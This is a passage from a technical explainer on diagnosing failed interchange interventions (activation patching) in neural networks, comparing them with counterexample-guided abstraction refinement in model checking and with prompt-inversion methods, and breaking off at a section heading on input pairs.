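# Diagnosing why an interchange intervention fails on a neural network

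## What an interchange intervention tests and what its failure leaves open

An interchange intervention is an experiment on a neural network. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal numbers with the ones it computed on a different input, lets the run finish, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The experiment is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks carry out. Many papers in the field call it activation patching.

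Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. These numbers are the network's activations. A language model computes one list per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Anyone who has the network's weights can read any activation and change it during a run. But the activations aren't labeled with what they represent, so a researcher can know all the arithmetic without knowing what algorithm it carries out.

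A network's outputs are little help in working out which algorithm it uses. A network that adds three digits, a+b+c, without ever making a mistake might add a and b first and then c, start with b and c, or add all three in one step. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any such task, because you can always add useless steps.

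To test one candidate, the researcher writes it as a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from the others. The candidate here has the inputs a, b and c, one intermediate variable S = a+b, and the output S+c. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the method with this same task in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher then needs an alignment map, which is a claim about where the network represents each variable. It might assign S to the activations of layer 3 at the final token, or to some directions in the space of those activations. The site is the layer and token position where the researcher replaces activations.

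### One swap worked by hand

Let the base input, whose run the researcher alters, be (5,3,6). Let the source input, whose run supplies the replacement activations, be (1,1,0).

We start with the high-level model because its behaviour is fully known. On the base input, S is 8 and the output is 14. On the source input, S is 2 and the output is 2. If we run the base input again but set S to its source value of 2, the output becomes 2+6=8.

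The researcher then runs the network on (1,1,0) and records the activations that the map assigns to S. Next, the researcher runs the network on (5,3,6), replaces the newly computed activations for S with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the output is 8, the network and the high-level model agree on this pair of inputs, and if it is anything else, the intervention has failed.

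The prediction amounts to saying that the patched run should end as an ordinary run on (1,1,6) would. What comes out instead depends on what the site really carries. Assuming that the rest of the network goes on adding as usual, the possibilities are these:

| What the site carries | Sum in the patched run | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a and b, added or separate | 1+1+6 | 8 |
| a alone | 1+3+6 | 10 |
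| b alone | 5+1+6 | 12 |
| c alone | 5+3+0 | 8 |
| b and c, added or separate | 5+1+0 | 6 |
| a and c, added or separate | 1+3+0 | 4 |
| all three | 1+1+0 | 2 |
| none of them | 5+3+6 | 14 |

In the fourth row, a site that carries only c also produces 8, so even a success with this pair would be weak evidence. This coincidence occurs in only 55,252 of the million possible pairs of base and source inputs, so running more pairs soon exposes it. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the two outputs to match for every pair, and require the same result for a second variable that holds c. With three digits, a computer can check all million pairs, but with sentences a researcher has to sample.

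Testing more input pairs does not help with the first row, because when the whole site is swapped, a site that holds a and b separately passes every test that a site holding their sum would pass.

### The condition behind the test

The swap samples from a stricter requirement, which comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Erik, in an Alignment Forum post that compares three ways of testing interpretability hypotheses, describes it as agreement between two routes. On the first route the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the resulting activations into values of the high-level variables. On the second the researcher translates the intervention first and carries it out on the high-level model. Both routes have to arrive at the same values. In the notation of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed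 Neural Representations*, close to the letter:

$$\tau\big(N_{i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

N is the network, H the high-level model, x an input, i an intervention on the network, and τ the translation from activations to high-level values. The equation must hold for every input and every intervention that τ can translate.

The alignment map supplies τ. It assigns a set of activations to each variable and needs a function that turns those activations into a value of the variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, build this function from natural runs, meaning runs on real inputs with nothing replaced. If the input (1,1,0) produces certain activations at the site, those activations stand for S=2, because S is 2 on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of S, no such function exists and the claim fails immediately.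 The function is undefined for activations that no input produces.

This last restriction is weaker than it looks because it applies to each variable's activations separately. The activations for S have to come from some real input, and so do the activations for c, but the definition doesn't require that a single real input could produce both, along with everything else the base run has already computed. The theory also requires agreement on these mixtures.

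In practice researchers report a score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For one variable S aligned with a site Z, over a set D of pairs of a base input x and a source input x′:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{Z\leftarrow x'}(x) = H_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)\,\big]$$

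The first term in the bracket is the network's output on x when the site holds its activations from x′. The second is the high-level model's output on x when S has its value from x′. The indicator is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama adds, defines the score the same way.

IIA depends only on outputs, whereas the two-route condition also covers the intermediate variables. Erik notes that an IIA of 100% therefore does not prove that the high-level model is a correct abstraction. In his extreme example, the network and the model always output the same constant, so the model would pass whatever its internal structure.

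### Why one failure names no culprit

Suppose that the patched run on (5,3,6) gives something other than 8. The tempting conclusion is that the network does not compute a+b and then add c. But the algorithm alone never predicted 8. The prediction needed at least three premises:

- The algorithm is right. The network adds a and b, adds c to the result, and lets a and b affect the output in no other way.
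- The map is right. The activations that the researcher replaced carry S, all of it, and nothing else that later layers use.
- The network computes as usual from the patched state (the activations at the site after the replacement). Later layers treat this state, next to whatever the base run left elsewhere, as they would treat the activations of a natural run.

Together, the three premises imply that the replacement removes 8, installs 2 and leaves 6 alone, and that the later layers add 2 and 6. Without any one of them, the predicted output of 8 no longer follows. A wrong output therefore shows that at least one premise is false, but not which, and the three allow seven combinations of false premises. Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics experiments in 1906. The prediction also depends on more basic premises, such as that the code replaced the right numbers and that the network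 gets both inputs right without intervention.

Each premise has a rival explanation of the failure attached to it, and it pays to state these exactly.

The high-level model may be wrong, meaning that in natural runs the network computes its answer differently from how the model describes, and no map of the kind under consideration (say, any subspace at any site) would make the model's predictions correct. For example, the network might add b and c first, or it might compute a+b and then do something other than add c to it.

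The alignment map may be wrong. In that case, the network computes S and uses it as the model describes, but S is at another site or in other directions, or the chosen activations carry something besides S. A different map of the same kind would pass the test. An introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab notes that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss causal structure that is there.

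The intervention may also fail because the replacement puts the network into a combination of activations that no real input produces, and the later layers respond to it in a way they never do in natural runs.

The worked pair can produce such a combination. Digits are never negative, so S is at least as large as a in every natural run. After the swap S is 2, but traces of a=5 may survive at sites the patch did not touch. If a later component compares the two, it receives a combination that never occurred in training, and its output could be anything. Erik describes the damage as spreading in two steps. At first, each part of the network still holds activations that some input produces, and only their combination is new. Then a later part computes from that combination, and its own activations may be ones that no input produces.

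The wrong output sometimes narrows down the cause, but an output of 6 would fit three different explanations. The network may add b and c first and hold their sum at the site, in which case the algorithm is wrong. It may instead add a and b first, but only in a later layer, while the chosen site still holds b and c separately. In that case the algorithm is right and the map is wrong. Or the algorithm and the map may both be correct, but the mismatch between S=2 and a=5 activates a component that subtracts 2 from the total. One can build three small networks that fail on this task, each for a different one of these reasons.

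The explanations can also be true at the same time. For example, a network could add b and c first, the site could carry b alone, and copying b across could activate a component that is inactive in natural runs. If the map and the algorithm are both wrong, correcting only the map may leave the test failing, and it would be a mistake to infer that the old map was correct.

People disagree about whether the high-level model is still acceptable if the third explanation is true. Under the formal definition it is not, because the two routes give different results on an intervention that the definition covers, so the model is not an abstraction of the network under that map. A researcher who plans to edit activations should probably accept that conclusion, since edited runs are the ones that matter for their work. Someone who only wants to know how the network processes real inputs has less reason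 to accept it. Erik, discussing a network with a spare copy of a mechanism, doubts that the copy is "important for the output" if behaviour on actual inputs is the only concern. The same doubt applies to a component that no actual input activates.

A similar problem arises in software verification. There, a solver can often run a feasibility check to decide whether a counterexample occurs in the real system, but a failed interchange intervention comes with no such check.

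### How distributed alignment search learns a map

Early work mostly aligned a variable with a group of whole neurons, that is, with individual entries in a layer's list of numbers. Networks need not store variables that way, and Geiger and colleagues (2023) give a small example in which assuming that they do is enough to make an interchange intervention fail.

Their network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when they add up to more than 1.8. It gives the correct output for all four input pairs. The high-level model has one variable for each input. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, replacing the first variable's base value with its source value makes the high-level model output "true". In the network, the hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94)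 for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying the first hidden number from the source into the base run gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the intervention fails.

The intervention succeeds if the rotation is undone first. In the new coordinates the base state is (0,1) and the source state is (1,1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1,1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which the network classifies as "true". Geiger and colleagues call the original negative conclusion "spurious". The failed swap also produced a state, (0.60, 0.94), that none of the four inputs produces. A wrong map can thus lead to unnatural states, which is part of why the explanations are hard to tell apart.

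In a real network nobody knows the angle. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. For each pair of inputs the procedure takes the activations at the site in both runs and rotates them into new coordinates. It replaces the first k coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish. If R is the matrix whose k perpendicular rows of unit length pick out those coordinates, and h and h′ are the base and source activations, the patched activations are

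$$h + R^{\top}R\,(h' - h)$$

so the base run keeps everything outside the subspace. The procedure then compares the network's output with the output that the high-level model predicts for the same swap, and adjusts R to shrink the difference. Only the rotation trains; the network and the high-level model stay frozen. The researcher still chooses the site and the number of dimensions k by hand. Replacing all the activations at the site, with no choice of subspace, is a full-vector patch.

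A high DAS score doesn't show what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model, on sentence pairs that differ in one word. The high-level model had a variable for whether the first word entails the second (as "dog" entails "mammal"). DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00, but a second rotation split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. The subspace held the identities of the two words rather than the entailment relation between them, just as a site might hold a and b but not their sum.

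### Why an intermediate score is hard to read

Researchers usually get a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.7, which does not mean that the algorithm is 70% right.

How good a score of 0.7 is depends on what a useless patch would score. On the three-digit task, a patch that changes nothing still matches the prediction when the base and source inputs have the same S, which is true of 6.7% of all pairs, so 0.7 is about two-thirds of the way from chance to a perfect score. On a task with two possible answers, a useless patch scores about 0.5, so 0.7 is only two-fifths of the way. The score also depends on which pairs are chosen, since including more pairs with equal S would raise it without adding any information about the network.

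Even with the baseline settled, each of the three explanations can produce a score of about this size by itself.

There is direct evidence that an intervention can fail because of the map even when the algorithm is right. Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Chance on this task is about 0.5. They tested a high-level model that computes the two equalities first and then compares them. At the first layer, a brute-force search over groups of neurons scored at most 0.60. The neuron-aligned map closest to the one DAS had learned scored 0.73, and DAS itself reached 1.00 in its best setting. Someone who stopped at 0.73 might have rejected an algorithm that describes the network perfectly. The site matters as much as the directions. With the same algorithm, DAS got no higher than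 0.67 at the second layer and 0.53 at the third.

Counting the input pairs in the a+b+c task shows how often a swap creates a state that no natural run allows. In 24.75% of all pairs, the S that the swap installs is smaller than the base input's a or b. A network with the right algorithm and the right map that failed on exactly those pairs would have an IIA of about 0.75.

For the algorithm, the closest case is an experiment by Pîslar and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then used DAS to look for partial sums in each layer. Up to layer 4 they could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. In between, every partial sum had an intermediate IIA, which was highest for the sum of the first two numbers. They conclude that a single layer represents different quantities for different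 inputs, so adding a+b first and then c is the right description for only some inputs.

The network may well use different algorithms for different inputs. The combined models, which switch between algorithms depending on the input, account for more inputs at each level of IIA than the single algorithms do, which supports this reading. But the same plateau would appear if the subspaces were slightly off for all inputs, or if some swaps put the network in states it never otherwise enters. An average over pairs doesn't show which pairs failed, so it can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

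## How model checkers decide whether a counterexample is real

Model checking is a way to prove that a circuit or program can never do something its designers want to rule out, such as letting two devices write to the same memory at once. A model checker searches the states the system can reach for a forbidden one. A state is one complete assignment of values to the system's variables, so every extra variable multiplies the number of possible states. A circuit with 500 one-bit registers has up to 2^500 states, too many for any computer to visit one by one.

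When a system has too many states to check, the usual remedy is to merge many states into one and check the smaller system. An error in the smaller system may be real, or it may exist only because of the merging. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gave model checkers an automatic way to find out which, usually called CEGAR.

### The procedure on four states

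Suppose a system has four states, where 1 is the initial state and 4 is the error. Its only transitions are from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. The error is unreachable because no transition leads out of 2. CEGAR reaches this conclusion as follows.

1. The checker merges concrete states into abstract ones. Suppose it puts 2 and 3 together, which gives the abstract states {1}, {2,3} and {4}.
2. It draws a transition between two abstract states whenever at least one member of the first leads to at least one member of the second. The abstract system therefore goes from {1} to {2,3} and from {2,3} to {4}.
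3. It looks for an abstract path to the error and finds {1}, {2,3}, {4}. Without such a path, the procedure would end here with a proof that the concrete system is safe.
4. It replays the path on the concrete system. It starts with state 1, computes every state that 1 leads to, and keeps those in {2,3}, which leaves only 2. Then it computes every state that 2 leads to and keeps those in {4}, which leaves nothing. The replay has stopped at 2, so the counterexample is spurious.
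5. It splits {2,3} into {2} and {3} and checks again. Now {1} leads to {2} and {3} leads to {4}, no path connects 1 with 4, and the checker reports that the system is safe.

If the concrete system also had a transition from 2 to 4, the replay would have reached state 4, and the checker would have reported the run 1, 2, 4 as a bug.

For a path through merged states B₁, B₂ and so on, the replay computes a sequence of sets:

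$$S_1 = I \cap B_1, \qquad S_i = \mathrm{Post}(S_{i-1}) \cap B_i$$

I is the set of initial states, and Post(S) is the set of states that the system can reach from S in one transition. The counterexample is real exactly when none of the sets is empty.

Programs often have too many states for a checker to list these sets, so it passes the same question to a solver as a logical formula. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) gives the general form, which states that the run begins in an initial state, takes a given number of legal steps and ends in an error. In the example, the run has three states, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the formula requires x₁=1, a transition from x₁ to x₂, a transition from x₂ to x₃, and x₃=4. The first two conditions force x₂ to be 2 and the last two force it to be 3, so the formula has no solution. The contradiction also shows how to separate 2 from 3.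 The condition "x is 2" follows from the first two conditions and is incompatible with the last two, so a checker that tracks it can distinguish the two values. Logicians call such a condition a Craig interpolant.

There can be more than one way to split a group of merged states. Clarke and colleagues give an example with twelve states merged into groups of three. The replay passes through the first two groups, reaches only state 9 in the third, and stops there. State 7, in the same group, has a transition onward, but no run along this path reaches it. State 8 is also unreached and has no transition onward. The split has to separate 9 from 7, but 8 can go with either. When many states are like 8, the choice affects how large the abstract system becomes. Finding the smallest adequate split is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in all cases, so Clarke and colleagues settle for a quick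 method that puts states like 8 with 7.

### When the verdict is exact

The procedure always gives a correct answer on a finite system if it has enough time and memory. Merging states can add behaviour, but every concrete run keeps an abstract counterpart, so if the abstract system is safe, the concrete one is too. The replay is exact, so any counterexample it reproduces is real. Each split increases the number of abstract states, which can't exceed the number of concrete states, so the splitting must end.

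Some counterexamples are endless runs, which the checker can't replay in full. For example, a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back always returns to red. If the checker merges green and yellow into "go", the abstract light can stay on "go" forever and violate that property. To test this counterexample, the checker only has to search for a concrete run that stays in "go" for three steps. Because "go" has only two members, such a run would visit one of them twice and could repeat that loop forever. The replay goes from red to green to yellow, but the next step returns to red, so this counterexample is also spurious.

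Clarke and colleagues also tried CEGAR on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers. Two other model checkers had failed to verify the processor, but CEGAR found a previously unknown bug after three refinement steps.

Software is harder to check because its state space can be infinite or too large to search exhaustively. *Explicit-Value Analysis Based on CEGAR and Interpolation* (Beyer and Löwe, 2012) describes a short program with a loop that counts its own iterations. An error would occur only if a flag were positive, but the program sets the flag to 0 and never changes it. A checker that records the value of every variable finds a new state on each pass through the loop and eventually runs out of time or memory. CEGAR begins by recording no values, finds a spurious path to the error, and uses that path to identify the flag as a variable it needs to track. It can then prove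 the program correct without counting the iterations.

For some programs, refinement may never finish. A refinement can remove all error paths of one length and leave longer ones, and in an infinite system there may always be a longer one. Rümmer notes that a related algorithm, interpolation-based model checking, is typically not guaranteed to give an answer on infinite state spaces, although it tends to do well in practice. Solvers also hit time limits. In these cases the checker returns "unknown" rather than a wrong verdict.

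### The same question for a patched network

In the four-state example, a patched run corresponds to putting the system into state 3 by hand and watching it move to 4. The system really does go from 3 to 4, but it never reaches 3 on its own. Likewise, the researcher computes the patched run exactly, so its output is a fact about the network, but there may be no input that leads to the patched state.

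On a small enough task, checking whether any input produces the patched state already helps. The earlier swap from (1,1,0) into (5,3,6) should have given 8 but gave 6. If the site holds b and c, either summed or separate, and the rest of the network holds only a, the patched state is the same as in an ordinary run on (5,1,0). If the 6 comes instead from the mismatch between S=2 and a=5, no input produces the patched state. There are only a thousand inputs, so a computer can run the network on all of them and look for the patched state. A match rules out the explanation that the network was in an unnatural state.

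A model checker computes its abstract system from the concrete one, using a map it has fixed in advance, so every concrete run has an abstract counterpart and a spurious path can have only one cause. If the path is infeasible, Beyer and Löwe write, "the violation is due to a too coarse abstract model", and the remedy is to split abstract states. With interchange interventions, by contrast, a researcher proposes the high-level causal model and the alignment map instead of computing the model from the network, and may be wrong about both.

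Even when the search finds a match, the fault could therefore still lie in the algorithm or the map, because the search finds (5,1,0) whether the site holds b+c or holds b and c separately. Finding no match is even less conclusive, because the algorithm and the map can also be wrong when the state is unreachable. Revising the algorithm is a separate problem, because there is no equivalent of splitting that is certain to improve a failed hypothesis.

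A successful interchange intervention also establishes less than a successful model check. When the abstract system is safe, the checker has proved that every run of the concrete system is safe, but a researcher whose interventions succeed on every sampled pair has learned only about those pairs.

### Searching with a computer or a verifier

Deciding whether a patched state is reachable in a language model requires defining the state first. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which the layers after the site use the previous layer's activations at several token positions. The patched state is therefore the whole layer's activations, with replaced activations at the site and base activations everywhere else. A full-vector patch takes the vector at the site from a natural run, so only its combination with the activations at other positions can be new. When the researcher replaces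 only a subspace, the vector itself is usually new as well.

Enumerating all prompts is infeasible unless they are very short. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10^45 possible ten-token prompts.

A neural-network verifier tries to settle such questions without running every input. Given a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, it looks for an allowed input that meets the condition. To test whether patched activations are reachable, one could cut the network off at the patched layer and search for an allowed input that produces them. A common kind of verifier computes upper and lower bounds on each unit's output over the whole input set. If the bounds exclude the condition, they prove that no allowed input meets it. If they are too loose to exclude it, the verifier divides the problem into cases and computes tighter bounds for each, much as CEGAR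 splits a merged state.

Verifying a ReLU network is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. Each ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has two cases, and a network with 300 units can have up to 2^300 combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of these in practice, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

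The annual VNN-COMP competition shows roughly what the tools can attempt. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 benchmarks included ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Each query has a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours, enough for 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each. A tool that can't finish a query in time reports a timeout and scores nothing for it.

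Verifiers are further from handling language models than the size of VGG-16 suggests. A typical query covers one image and small changes to its pixels, whereas reachability covers every possible input, and the bounds loosen as the set of inputs grows. Text is also difficult because verifiers usually work on continuous ranges of numbers, while a prompt is a sequence of tokens, and most points between two tokens' vectors correspond to no token. If the verifier proves that nothing in the whole range reaches the patched state, then no prompt does. If it finds a point that does, that point may not correspond to a prompt, which would make it a spurious counterexample like those in model checking.

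Even on small networks, "exact" verification is limited by rounding, because verifiers often reason about ideal real numbers that computers can only approximate. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted it, as Ladner and colleagues explain. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed piece of software. They admit that the results of borderline cases can still change with the details of the arithmetic. A query about reaching one precise vector is always borderline, because even the smallest rounding difference means the output no longer matches.

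### Recovering the prompt from the patched state

The search is far easier for transformers that generate text, because they process tokens from left to right. The activations at a token therefore depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses this property in an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at all its positions. SIPIT tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the activations there, then keeps that token and repeats the process at the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, it needs at most T×V trials, which is 320,000 in the example above instead of 10^45.

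The method relies on each position having only one match. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts give different activations at their last token with probability one over the model's random initial weights. Their proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is very smooth (real-analytic), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it.

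The theorem covers transformers that read from left to right and use smooth activation functions such as GELU, after any finite number of training steps. It doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions. Someone can also break the one-to-one property deliberately, such as by giving two tokens the same vector. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them, but the experiments suggest that rounding makes little difference. About five billion comparisons between prompts found no collisions in any model or layer. Reducing the precision of the weights to four or eight bits didn't produce any either.

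Nikolaou and colleagues then ran SIPIT on GPT-2 small, using gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt.

The same algorithm can check whether a prompt of a given length could produce the patched state. A researcher runs it on the patched activations, and if no token matches at some position, no such prompt exists. Gradients don't make it faster to rule a state out, because the researcher has to try the entire vocabulary at the position where the search fails. The random-order runs took about 194 seconds per token and on average would have tried half the vocabulary, so trying all of it at one position would take a manageable six and a half minutes or so on the same hardware.

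The search has to try every token, because failing to find a match in a partial search doesn't prove that the state is unreachable. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant on GPT-2 small that first finds a good point in the continuous space of token vectors and then chooses a real token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly in its baseline setting and 97.5% with a wider choice of candidates. Used as a feasibility check, even the better version would wrongly classify 2.5% of natural states as unreachable. Its mistakes are detectable, because running the correct tokens reproduces the given activations with an error of around 10^−11, and a wrong token raises the error by about ten orders of magnitude. But a patched state that no prompt produces would also give a large error, so the error alone can't distinguish a poor search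 from an unreachable state. SIPIT recovered every prompt in the same comparison, in 0.65 seconds per token.

### Why exact reachability is too strict

For many language models, exact reachability can be decided with a reasonable amount of computation. Unfortunately, the state in question is almost always unreachable, and one can usually work this out without running anything.

When a researcher patches a single token before the last one in the prompt, the last token still has its activations from the base run at that moment. Only the base prompt produces those activations, so only the base prompt could reach the patched state. But the base prompt produces the original activations at the patched site, so no input reaches the patched state unless the patch changed nothing. This is true whether the researcher replaced a subspace or the full vector, and whether or not the high-level model is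 right.

If the site is the last token, the activations at earlier positions determine every token but the last. With a full-vector patch, the new activations identify the source prompt, so the state is reachable only if the two prompts are the same up to their last token. In that case, the patched run repeats the source run. With a subspace patch, the state is reachable only if one of the V possible last tokens produces exactly the patched vector. These tokens give a few tens of thousands of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a match is very unlikely, and a researcher can check for one by trying every token.

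*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for activation steering, where a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations at every position. Almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activations. Even a vector built to force a match at one position leads to a mismatch at the next. The proof doesn't cover interchange interventions, which replace activations with those from another run, but the argument from the last token does.

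The result from the three-digit task therefore doesn't carry over to a trained transformer. The idealised network in that task held only b and c at the site and a elsewhere, so the patched state was identical to that of an ordinary run on (5,1,0). A transformer trained on the same task would still have traces of the base input's 3 and 6 at other positions. Later layers might ignore these traces completely and treat the state just as they treat (5,1,0), but the activations would differ. The search would report "unreachable" both for this harmless state and for the impossible combination of S=2 and a=5. It would also report "unreachable" for nearly all successful interventions, so that result can't explain why others fail.

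Model checkers don't have this problem because they can discard an unreachable error. Interpretability researchers create unreachable states on purpose, so the useful question for them is whether the later layers respond to the patched state as they would to some natural state, even if the two states are not numerically equal.

One option is to accept a near match. SIPIT still recovers the right prompt if each vector is off by less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that different tokens would give at that position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two last-token vectors among 100,000 prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, so no single tolerance suits the whole network.

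Being near a natural state also doesn't guarantee natural behaviour. In three small chat models, Mishra and colleagues matched the steered activations at each position to the nearest token. This usually recovered the original prompt, even though steering had changed how the models responded to it. In those cases, the nearest natural state was the one before steering, and the small difference between the two states changed the behaviour. The same difficulty applies to statistical measures of distance from natural activations.

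A researcher can also check whether a combination of variables, rather than activations, is possible, such as whether any input makes S equal 2 while a is 5. On the three-digit task, a thousand evaluations of the high-level model give an exact answer. If a survives elsewhere in the network, the installed S is incompatible with it in 33% of all pairs of base and source inputs, because b would have to be negative or greater than 9. The researcher can compare the failure rate on those pairs with the rate on the rest. This is similar to how a model checker merges states that differ only in irrelevant details. But the researcher has to know which quantities the later layers use, and the check will miss the effect of a component that nobody has noticed, such as one that compares S with a.

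## Ruling out errors in the task, the code and the scoring

A failed intervention is evidence about the algorithm, the map or the patched state only if the experiment worked as intended. The code may have replaced the wrong numbers, the network may be bad at the task, or the scoring may have missed a partial success. Any of these problems can produce a low IIA, and all are easy to check, so they are worth checking first.

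### Patches with known results

For a few patches, the right output is known in advance, which makes them good tests of the code.

| Patch | Expected result | What a deviation means |
|---|---|---|
| The base run's own activations, at the site | The unpatched output, up to rounding | The code changes activations that it should only copy, or the two runs use different settings |
| The source's vector for the only token that differs, at the input to the first layer | The source output | The patch goes to the wrong position or layer, or never takes effect |
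| The source's activations at every position of one layer | The first token of the source output | Later layers still read something from the base run |
| All dimensions of the site, through the DAS rotation | The same output as a full-vector patch | The rotation matrix is not orthogonal |

A self-patch should reproduce the unpatched output, including any mistakes, even where that output differs from the correct answer. Faulty code also passes this test if it never inserts anything or if it reads and writes at the same wrong position.

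The one-token swap catches both errors. It needs two prompts of equal length that differ in a single token. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of vision-language models, requires the same of its text pairs. At the input to the first layer, all other tokens have the same vectors in both runs, so swapping the vector that differs turns the base run into the source run.

The third test works because each transformer layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers take only that total as input. The swap has to cover every position. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) copied the whole residual stream at only the last token of multiple-choice questions, in layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. On 44 pairs with different option labels, the output was the source's label only 13.6% of the time. This was not a bug, and presumably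 happened because later layers could still use the base prompt's labels at earlier positions.

Even a whole-layer swap guarantees only the first token of the answer. The model runs all its layers again to produce the second token, and the layers below the patch still hold base activations for the prompt. Guaranteeing a longer answer requires swapping the input to the first layer.

A whole-layer swap works at any layer, so it can't reveal an error in layer numbering. *Attribution Patching*, a guide to patching methods, inserts activations at the start of a layer, so code that inserts them at the end of the layer with the same number is one layer off. The one-token swap reveals this error if other tokens follow the one that differs. By the end of the first layer, attention has already moved information from the base token to those later positions, so the output will differ from the source output,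 if only slightly.

### Inputs that the network gets right

Suppose a network adds a and b first, as the high-level model describes, but computes 1+1 as 3. Copying S from (1,1,0) into the run on (5,3,6) then gives 9 instead of 8. The test fails even though the algorithm and the map are right.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards every input that the network answers wrongly before testing an interpretation, even for a network with 99.7% accuracy. The network has to answer both the base and the source correctly. In the three-digit task, it's also worth checking (1,1,6), because the prediction assumes that the network would get that sum right.

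The filter should use the experiment's own prompts, not an easier question about the variable. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) asked the multimodal model Qwen3.5-9B about spatial facts in images. The model reported the initial state correctly in 100 of 160 cases, but in 50 of those 100 it failed to work out the state after a described change. A filter based only on the question about the initial state would have kept those 50 cases.

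Filtering limits the conclusion to inputs that the network gets right. To study the errors too, a researcher can take the expected answer from the network's own source run instead of an answer key. Muratore and Mathis did this with science questions. They tested 111 pairs whose source question Gemma answered wrongly. Patching a subspace trained on Gemma's own answer probabilities transferred the wrong answer 85.9% of the time. Scoring against an answer key would have counted those transfers as failures.

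### What happened on Alpaca's wrong answers

An early test shows how much task errors can lower IIA. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price lay between two limits. Its accuracy was 85%. Their high-level model had one true-or-false variable for whether the price was above the lower limit and another for whether it was below the upper limit. They used a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace and reported the highest IIA over all the layers and token positions they tried.

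| Inputs | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation with the IIA pattern on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Only those answered correctly | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 answered wrongly | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

IIA reached 0.71 where accuracy was zero. This is possible because IIA compares only the patched output with the high-level prediction. If Alpaca incorrectly computes whether the price in the base input is above the lower limit, replacing that variable with a correct value from the source input removes the mistake.

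Some of the matches are probably accidents, because the task has only two answers. For example, the right answer is "no" both for a base price of $1.50 with limits of $2.50 and $7.50 and for a source price of $9.50 with limits of $3.50 and $8.50. Copying "above the lower limit" from the source should change the base answer to "yes". If Alpaca had wrongly answered "yes" to the base question, a patch that did nothing would count as a success. The same is true for any wrongly answered input where the swap should reverse the correct answer.

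Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs but narrowly misses the right output. The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence for this than the 0.71. A patch that does nothing scores the same at every site, so its accidental matches can't explain why largely the same sites did well on both sets of inputs.

The drop from 0.88 to 0.71 with the same high-level model is the important result for diagnosis. If a network is often wrong on a task, its errors alone could make a good hypothesis look mediocre.

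### Pairs that can show an effect

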